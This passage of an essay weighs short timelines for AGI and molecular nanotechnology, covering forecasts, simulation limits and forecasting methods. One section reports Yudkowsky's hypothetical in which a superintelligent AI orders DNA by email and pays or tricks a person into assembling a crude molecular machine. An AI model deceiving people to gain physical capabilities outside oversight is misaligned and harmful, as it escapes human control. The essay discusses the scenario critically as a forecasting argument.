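J. Storrs Hall told *Wired* in 1995 that he expected the assembler in 2010, but by about 2009 he expected AI to come first. In Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, he guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that, or roughly 2019 and 2029. He called this a futurist's intuition. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, he gave 2030 or even 2040 for nanotechnology, because he didn't expect anyone to fund the large effort that might produce laboratory prototypes within ten years.

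Hall made a more modest claim about AI than later writers have. He thought it could shorten the time between the first laboratory nanomachines and useful products, because something like a molecular spacesuit would need an enormous amount of engineering. He didn't say that AI would make the first nanomachines.

### Ten thousand more researchers

The stronger claim is that AGI would do the research that people have neglected. Very few scientists work on mechanosynthesis, and the Canadian company CBN made its progress with about fifty people. AGI would be software, so its owner could copy it. If a company ran a million copies and assigned 1% of them to MNT, it would have 10,000 researchers, two hundred times as many as CBN. These copies wouldn't need a product to sell in the meantime, which would remove much of the difficulty that has kept investors away.

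Yudkowsky (2007), in a chapter written for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined how an AI much smarter than people might do it:

1. The AI learns to design proteins that fold into the shapes it wants and work together.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to companies that make such molecules to order.
3. It pays or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
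5. The crude machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

He thought this might take about a week from the moment the AI could solve the protein folding problem. He admitted he couldn't supply the details, but argued that a smarter mind would find another route if one was blocked.

AI has since made great progress on the first step. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, yet six years later nobody has built the machine in the beaker. This suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool and he was describing a mind that could also plan all the later steps. The fifth step requires a crude manipulator to build a better one, which is also the unproven part of Drexler's route.

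*AI 2027* describes a superintelligent AI that directs human workers and converted factories to make robots, which then help build more factories. The scenario doesn't depend on molecular machines, but the same reasoning would apply to them. An AI with thousands of robotic laboratories could test many designs at once instead of having to deduce the right one from a few emails. This is more believable than the one-week beaker scenario, but it would take longer because somebody has to build the robots and laboratories first.

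### What intelligence can't speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to estimate how much very capable AI would speed up science. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is well above AGI as defined here, so the fast progress he describes might start some time after AGI arrives.

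He compared intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are little use without planes, and listed five things that could play the part of the planes. He applied the list mainly to biology, but it is easy to apply to MNT:

- **The speed of the outside world.** A microscope has to cool down, and a chemist has to make each new tool molecule. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
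- **Data.** Cowie and colleagues' main table of carbon placements covers 351 attempts, all on one kind of surface.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are. This is probably less of a problem for a stiff machine in a vacuum than for a living cell.
- **People.** A government that fears self-copying machines may forbid the work, and an AI that respects the law would then have to stop.
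- **Physical law.** If no reliable set of reactions exists, no amount of thought will produce one.

Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing better instruments. He guessed that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, and he was very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. At the same tenfold rate, MNT research that would take people 80 years would take 8. But he was optimistic about biology partly because he thought that many, perhaps most, of its big discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. This reason is much weaker for MNT, because a molecular factory needs tools that make better tools, and each generation of tools has to work before the next can start.

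Nobody knows whether the factory is five generations of tools away or five hundred. If it is twenty, and each generation takes three months to build and test, the work will take five years even if the AI designs every generation instantly. Ten thousand researchers could try many versions of each generation at once, which would make failure less likely, but they couldn't test the twentieth before the nineteenth existed. To finish sooner, they would have to skip generations or build each one faster.

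In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that Amodei seemed to assume AI would stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Another reader pointed to his footnote, where he expected AI to keep improving itself but thought other limits would reduce the effect. The commenter is right that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop near the human level. But if laboratory work limits the speed of progress, a much smarter AI would be faster only by needing fewer experiments, so the dispute depends on how much of that work AI can replace with thought or calculation.

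### Calculation in place of experiment

Because chemists know the equations that govern chemical reactions, an AI could in principle test its designs on a computer and build only the final version. But accurate calculations become extremely slow as the number of atoms grows. The computing time for the method chemists usually treat as their standard of accuracy grows as the seventh power of the system's size. For density functional theory (DFT), a faster approximation, it grows roughly as the third power. The table assumes that a small system takes an hour by the accurate method and a minute by DFT.

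| Size of system | Accurate method | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| 2 times as large | 5 days | 8 minutes |
| 10 times as large | 1,100 years | 17 hours |
| 100 times as large | 11 billion years | 2 years |

These times are for one arrangement of the atoms. To simulate a reaction, a chemist has to repeat the calculation for about every femtosecond of the reaction, which is a millionth of a billionth of a second. Each device in Drexler's nanofactory carries out one operation in a microsecond, or a billion such steps. At a second per step, simulating one operation would take about 32 years.

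In practice, chemists fully calculate only the few atoms that react, and only during the reaction. For some systems, they also have shortcuts that greatly reduce the computing the accurate method needs. But every shortcut adds an error, and small errors matter here. In CBN's experiment, the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds differed by about 0.06 electronvolts, and the errors of ordinary DFT are often larger than that. Common versions of DFT also need corrections to account for the weak attraction between surfaces that touch without bonding, which affects how molecular bearings and gears would run.

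AI may find much better shortcuts. Researchers already train models to imitate long calculations using a tiny fraction of the computation, and one model trained only on crystals also worked well for liquids and gases. Critics answer that a model trained on calculations reproduces their errors, and that only experiments can reveal where those errors matter. AlphaFold's developers trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Nobody has a similar collection of measurements for reactions between molecular tools and diamond.

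People disagree mainly about how much an AI could achieve without new experiments. Some believers think that ten thousand brilliant scientists with a billion years to think could achieve molecular nanotechnology from existing data, without a laboratory. Sceptics reply that a billion years of thought won't tell you how many fingers someone is holding up behind her back. That comparison is too pessimistic, because the equations of chemistry are known. But if the equations take too much computation to solve and the approximations can't be trusted, the scientists would still need experiments to find out which approximation was right. An AGI might need far fewer experiments than people do, but it would very probably need some at each new stage.

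### What AI had designed by 2026

Protein design is the best evidence for the optimists. Amodei considered AlphaFold and AlphaProteo a proof of principle for AI in biology. AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind system, designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. In its published tests, between 9% and 88% of the designs worked, depending on the target, except for one target where none did. These results are very good by the field's standards, but the designers learned which proteins worked by making them.

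In 2023 Google DeepMind also used AI to predict 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which it expected to be stable. Predicting that a crystal is stable doesn't show how to make it. Researchers at an automated laboratory in Berkeley reported the same year that its robots had made most of nearly sixty target compounds in 17 days, but outside chemists who examined the data argued that none of the products was new. The robots could work day and night but were much less reliable at identifying what they had made.

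Drexler is more hopeful about the design work. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argued that design would again be the bottleneck and that AI would set the pace. He also wrote that a long chain of developments remained, from protein systems through several more generations of materials and devices. In the version he emailed to subscribers, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, he told readers they could ignore these prospects "for most practical purposes", since more ordinary advances from AI mattered enough.

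He has also launched MSEP.one, free software for designing molecular machines. A commenter in *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, an online discussion of the launch, complained that the field didn't need better designs. People had once expected engineered proteins to take over much of industry, the commenter wrote, yet hydrogen producers were building equipment based on the rare metal iridium instead of engineered enzymes. The commenter wanted an explanation for this and a plan for making molecular machines. This seems a fair criticism of design software. It is less damaging to the case for AGI, which could also work on the plan, but that is the slow part of the problem.

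### A conditional estimate

A forecaster can combine these arguments by giving a probability to each thing that has to happen. The inputs below are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

1. AGI arrives by the end of 2035: 50%.
2. MNT, or something about as capable, is feasible: 45%.
3. If both are true, MNT arrives within five years of AGI: 30%.

The chance of MNT by the end of 2040 through this route is 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.3, or about 7%. The 0.45 is the middle of Snodin's range for a broad class of nanoscale machinery. The middle of his range for the consequential grade, which is closer to MNT as defined here, is 15%. Using that figure instead lowers the result to about 2%.

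The calculation also shows how the MNT timeline depends on the AGI timeline. Suppose the forecaster gives MNT a 1% chance by 2040 if AGI has not arrived by 2035. Her overall estimate is still about 7%. If AGI arrives by 2035, she should raise it to about 14%, or about 15% if she adds the small chance that MNT comes by some other route. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, she should lower it to 1%.

Doubling any one input doubles the result, so the inputs that matter most are those on which reasonable people differ by the largest factor. The next table changes one input at a time. The low figure for AGI is roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might accept, and the high one is for someone who trusts the AI Futures Project. The feasibility figures are Snodin's lowest and highest. In the last row, the low figure is for someone who expects decades of laboratory work after AGI, and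 the high one is for someone who largely agrees with Yudkowsky.

| Input | Low value | MNT by 2040 | High value | MNT by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 20% | 2.7% | 90% | 12% |
| MNT feasible | 5% | 0.8% | 70% | 11% |
| MNT within five years of AGI, if feasible | 2% | 0.5% | 90% | 20% |

Of the three inputs, the date of AGI, which people argue about most, has the least effect on the estimated chance. It changes the chance by a factor of 4.5, compared with 14 for feasibility and 45 for the speed of development after AGI. The chance is 0.02% with all three inputs at their low values and 57% with all three at their high values.

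The third input has to apply to futures in which AGI arrives by 2035, and these may be unusually favourable to MNT. For example, AI progress might be equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2035, and MNT has a 50% chance of following within five years. If it is slow, both chances are 10%. The average chances are still 50% for AGI and 30% for MNT, but 90% of the futures with AGI by 2035 are fast ones, so the third input should be 46%. This raises the chance of MNT by 2040 from 7% to 10%.

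An early AGI would also leave more time to develop MNT. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, nine years would remain before the end of 2036. A 30% chance in five years is equivalent to a 47% chance in nine, if the yearly chance stays constant. With feasibility at 45%, MNT would then have a 21% chance of arriving within the decade, which is more than the weak short-timeline claim requires. With feasibility at 15%, the chance would be only 7%. Reaching a short MNT timeline this way therefore requires being fairly confident of a very early AGI and thinking that Drexler was probably not far wrong about the chemistry.

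If AGI comes five years later than she expects, her date for MNT should be about five years later too. Even if AGI comes on time, she can still be wrong about the chemistry, the number of tool generations or the government's willingness to allow the work. Her distribution for MNT should therefore be wider than her distribution for AGI and include a substantial chance that MNT never arrives. Her two short timelines also shouldn't be counted as separate evidence of rapid change, because her MNT timeline is largely based on her AGI timeline, with more assumptions added.

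## What evidence should a short timeline have to show, and do these have it?

A forecast that AGI or molecular nanotechnology will arrive within ten years is a long-range forecast, and researchers know little about how accurate such forecasts are. They know more about the faults that have made old forecasts impossible to grade, and a new forecast should at least avoid them.

### How far ahead people can forecast

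In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for the probabilities of political and economic events up to 25 years ahead, such as a change in a country's borders or defence spending. He wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", though people often cite him as having shown that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. When Tetlock published the scores in 2005, "long-term" mostly meant three to five years, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

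Many more long-range forecasts have come due since. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In a companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they wrote that these results undercut the common beliefs that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls the further ahead anyone looks.

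Open Philanthropy also reproduces an unpublished chart from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at assigning the right answer a probability above 50%. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so nobody knows how accurate the same people would be ten years ahead.

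These results give short timelines only limited support. By 1988 several countries had built nuclear weapons, so a specialist knew what a weapons programme needed and roughly how long one took. Nobody has that knowledge about AGI or a molecular factory. The results also don't show whom to trust about AI. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed its view much after four months of discussion.

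Muehlhauser had hoped to learn more from older forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He looked for studies that had graded many of them and commissioned a new one, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. Most of the old forecasts were too vague to grade, lacked probabilities, or had nothing to be compared with.

### Six tests

These faults suggest most of the requirements for a short timeline. The first is a threshold that somebody can judge. In 1964 forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. If a precise definition is too hard to write, a forecaster can name judges instead. A Metaculus question about a supposed new kind of nuclear reaction named two judges, with three physicists to settle any disagreement. Forecasters had to predict the judges' decision,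 which is at least a definite event, although judges can be biased or drop out.

The forecast should also rest on a measured quantity that is relevant to the threshold. Moravec was right about the speed of supercomputers, but speed turned out to be a poor measure of how close machines were to thinking. Measurement is necessary because people's impressions can be wrong even about the direction of an effect. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

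Next, the same method should have produced forecasts whose outcomes are known. AGI can arrive only once, so this record has to come from predicting nearer events. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. One group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most and was still doing so in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had improved. A record also needs a baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend, because anyone can build a perfect record from easy predictions like the world population staying above five billion.

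The conclusion should survive reasonable changes in the model. If changing one uncertain input moves the forecast date by thirty years, the date came mostly from the forecaster's choice of input. This requirement is much harder to meet for the strong short-timeline claim than for the weak one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that a certain model is right, and the model gives AGI a 60% chance within ten years. Even if every other model gives AGI no chance in that period, her total is 15%, which is enough for the weak claim. For the strong claim, she would have to give most of the weight to models that favour an early date.

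People without a stake in the answer should have checked the evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, and the problems have changed since, but outsiders had been relying on the test without knowing that the company taking it had access to most of the answers. Long-range forecasts often go unchecked too. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the best-known studies had never had their forecasts graded by their own authors or funders.

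Finally, the forecaster should state probabilities that somebody can score. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows the Brier scores for four forecasts of "an assembler by 2015".

| Probability given | Actual score, since no assembler appeared | Score if one had appeared |
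|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

In 2005 Treder called molecular manufacturing "likely" within ten years, but he gave no probability, so his forecast can't be scored. If he meant 70%, his Brier score would be 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% without knowing anything about the subject.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating the chance makes the expected score worse.

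A single result is little evidence for or against a low-probability forecast. If ten unrelated technologies each have a 10% chance of arriving by a given date, there is a 35% chance that none of them will. It takes 29 misses in a row to bring that chance below 5%. For forecasts of 50%, five misses are enough. The old failures are therefore evidence mainly against higher-probability forecasts, and they are weaker evidence than their number suggests because missed dates for the same technology aren't independent.

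### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues examined how well the main forecasting methods meet standards like these. Their review covers expert surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolation from measured trends. They also treat investment by technology companies as an implicit forecast. They found weaknesses in all of these:

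- Survey answers depend on the wording, and AI researchers are not trained forecasters.
- Prediction markets need a precise question, so they tend to use an easier threshold and get earlier dates. A market also ties up people's money until the question closes, which discourages bets on distant events.
- Models based on computing power depend on quantities that nobody knows to within a factor of ten, such as how much computation the brain does.
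- Extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

No AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody can check how well calibrated forecasters are on AGI itself. Nobody has systematically reproduced the most influential forecasting models, checked their code for errors or stress-tested them, as researchers would in climate science. Small teams built these models, and few competing ones exist.

The review rates six kinds of evidence for how consistent and independent they are, which is different from how accurately they predict a date.

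| Evidence | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AGI needs more than computing power |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and forecasters are an unrepresentative group |
| Model performance still improving predictably with more computing power and data | Medium | The pattern may break |
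| Particular dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to the inputs |
| Economic effects | Low | Different disciplines disagree |

The low rating for particular dates seems right, but the high rating for the shift in forecasts is harder to defend. Sarma and colleagues count the shift as a strong signal because several independent methods agree on it, but they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Investment has a similar problem as evidence, since the companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts.

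According to the review's own disclosure, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, from outlines by the lead researcher. The drafts contained invented papers, wrong dates, misattributed quotations and overconfident summaries. People corrected these, and each co-author separately checked every reference. They saw no sign that the models' errors favoured one side.

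The review still repeats one old mistake, the finding that expert forecasts of AI were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". Grace had shown in 2016 that this finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. A person could easily have made the same mistake, because the original paper does report the finding, and checking that a reference is genuine doesn't show whether its conclusion has held up. The review is also, by its own description, a synthesis and not a systematic review, so its ratings are informed judgements.

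Sarma and colleagues' main advice is to use forecasts to construct scenarios instead of arguing over exact probabilities. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could likewise prepare for early AGI with measures that are useful whenever it comes, an approach similar to robust decision making. They should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI independently completing software projects of several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

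By November 2026 AI had not clearly reached either. But the length of tasks it could complete and the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads were growing so fast that a government reviewing its triggers once a year could easily act too late. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about annual assessments. They also advise against automatic responses, because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, without much change in policy.

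The review doesn't cover molecular nanotechnology, but similar triggers for it might include another laboratory repeating CBN's carbon placement, a machine making thousands of placements unsupervised, and a crude manipulator building a better one.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor want a forecast to have a trusted model or a good set of similar cases behind it before a government uses it to restrict people, and no AGI timeline has either. People who expect AGI soon answer that a government that does nothing is also relying on a forecast, namely that AGI isn't close, and that no trusted model supports that forecast either.

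Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, tried to work out how much proof a short timeline needs. He agreed that "that's too wild" is a reasonable first reaction. When someone says that her start-up will be the next Google, we doubt her because there are millions of start-ups and almost none become Google. This gives her claim a low starting probability, and she then has to show what makes her company different. Karnofsky looked for the equivalent starting point for AI that could automate scientific research, and considered several:

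- **Economic history.** The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and such AI would make it grow far faster. Karnofsky said this made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend has it exploding between 2043 and 2065.
- **Effort so far.** Davidson's method gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036.
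- **Past hype.** From Muehlhauser's history, Karnofsky concluded that there had been one early period of excessive forecasts and not a long series of them.

He settled on a probability of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He also pointed out that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had produced much of the research he was citing.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the starting probability. The table shows how many times more likely the evidence must be if the technology is near than if it isn't. It uses four starting probabilities: Davidson's lowest, central and highest figures, and 3%, which is roughly what his method gives for molecular nanotechnology.

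| Starting probability | Needed to reach 10% | Needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 times | 99 times |
| 3% | 3.6 times | 32 times |
| 8% | 1.3 times | 11.5 times |
| 18% | Nothing more | 4.6 times |

Starting from a probability of 8%, almost any favourable evidence is enough to support the weak claim, so Karnofsky was right that its burden of proof is light. The strong claim needs evidence nine times as strong. For molecular nanotechnology, the earlier estimates imply that the 2026 carbon results are 1.5 to 3 times as likely if the technology is near as if it isn't. Even starting from 3%, which is too generous, those results aren't enough to support the weak claim.

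Sceptics also need evidence. Someone who starts at 8% and ends at 1% needs evidence that is almost nine times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near. The claim that nobody can predict AGI isn't such evidence. LeCun's argument that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence might be, but he would have to show that the missing abilities are necessary for most paid cognitive work and that nobody will supply them within ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with its median of 2050, would pass some of the six tests, since it uses a definite threshold and gives probabilities. But its date comes from collective judgement rather than a measured trend, and its experts have recently underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks.

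How much evidence a government needs also depends on what it plans to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm could be severe if AGI comes early and nobody has prepared, and that money spent on testing AI systems and hiring experts is useful even if AGI comes in 2050. But they also note that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and stop research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. A 10% probability of early AGI could therefore justify hiring experts without justifying regulation. Much of the disagreement over the burden of proof comes from treating these as the same decision.

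### Forecasts that pay

Some critics think money explains the forecasts better than evidence does. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, examines statements by prominent promoters of AGI and describes them as "deep hype". Ordinary hype promises something soon and fades when it doesn't appear. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check the promise now, and investors keep paying. The vagueness also lets people read their own hopes into AGI and lets its promoters change the product after a disappointment, a freedom that a company promising a better insulin doesn't have.

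This is a good explanation of why we would hear that AGI is coming even if it weren't. In the terms used earlier, it raises the rate of false alarms, so the bare announcement that AGI is near becomes weaker evidence. But it isn't evidence that AGI is far away, because a company can exaggerate to raise money and still turn out to be right. Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theory of how such promises work and doesn't test whether any of the forecasts are accurate.

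The theory fits Benaich's undefined "AGI 2027" and remarks such as Huang's that AGI has already arrived. It fits the AI Futures Project much less well, since its members give probabilities for particular years and have assessed their own errors. Amodei's call for slower development is also hard to explain as fundraising, although a leading company might gain if its rivals slowed down too. Sceptics can have interests as well. LeCun, for example, promotes a rival approach to AI.

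Status may matter more than money in molecular nanotechnology, where there is less money. A forecaster who announces a world-changing machine gets more attention than one who says that a difficult experiment might work in a decade. Karnofsky makes the related point that very many people believe their own cause is enormously important, and most of them must be wrong. He suggests comparing the arguments and the trustworthiness of the people making them, but this is hard for outsiders, who are the most likely to be misled.

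Hype can also make a forecast come true. Gordon Moore's observation that chips improved at a steady rate became a target for the industry, and Sarma and colleagues quote him calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of AGI have probably helped attract the money and people now devoted to it. Forecasts of the assembler attracted far less money and far fewer people.

### How the two technologies do

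The table applies the six tests to both claims for each technology. The grades are judgements, and some could reasonably be one grade higher or lower.

| Test | AGI, weak claim | AGI, strong claim | MNT, weak claim | MNT, strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold people can judge | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| A measured quantity that bears on it | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Resolved forecasts by the same method | Partly | No | No | No |
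| Survives changes in the model | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Checks by people without a stake | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Probabilities that can be scored | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Molecular nanotechnology has a better threshold than general-purpose AI. A factory that met Snodin's standard for speed and cost would be easy to recognize. People could disagree much more about whether an AI can do "most economically valuable cognitive work". Metaculus uses precise conditions for AI, but they are easier to meet.

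AI is improving on measures of time horizons, the Capabilities Index and ratings of ordinary office tasks. These measures are enough for the weak claim because it leaves plenty of room for them to be misleading. The strong claim requires them to track most of what AGI needs, and OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that reliability may be improving much more slowly than these measures. For nanotechnology, CBN's placement yields bear on whether Drexler's chemistry can work, so they can raise a low probability a little. No measurement shows how many steps remain before a factory.

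The track record for AI consists mainly of forecasts made one to four years ahead, with errors in both directions. That makes it hard to be more than 90% sure that current forecasts of AGI are too early, but it doesn't show that anyone can extend a trend for ten years and recognise the point at which it reaches AGI. Every forecast of the assembler whose date has passed has been wrong.

The strong claim for AGI is less sensitive to some assumptions than its critics suggest. Slower growth, a much lower starting point in other occupations or a sharp fall in investment would each delay the forecast dates by years, but many would still fall before 2036. The strong claim doesn't hold once a forecaster allows for the possibility that AI hardly improves at important parts of most jobs as time horizons lengthen. The weak claim still holds if the forecaster gives that possibility no more than an even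 chance and otherwise trusts the trend. For molecular nanotechnology, the last section's illustrative estimates for 2040 ranged from 0.02% to 57%, so the result depends almost entirely on the inputs.

METR and Epoch AI are independent of the companies whose AI they measure, except that they rely on them for some access and money. Outsiders have checked the case for AGI in 2027 or 2028 much less, because it relies on data about Anthropic that only METR has seen in full. No other laboratory seems to have repeated CBN's carbon placements.

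Several AGI forecasters have published full probability distributions, and some of their probabilities can be scored at the end of 2027. Nobody who accepts either short timeline for molecular nanotechnology seems to have published a comparable forecast. Snodin gives it a 4–5% probability by 2040, which amounts to rejecting both timelines.
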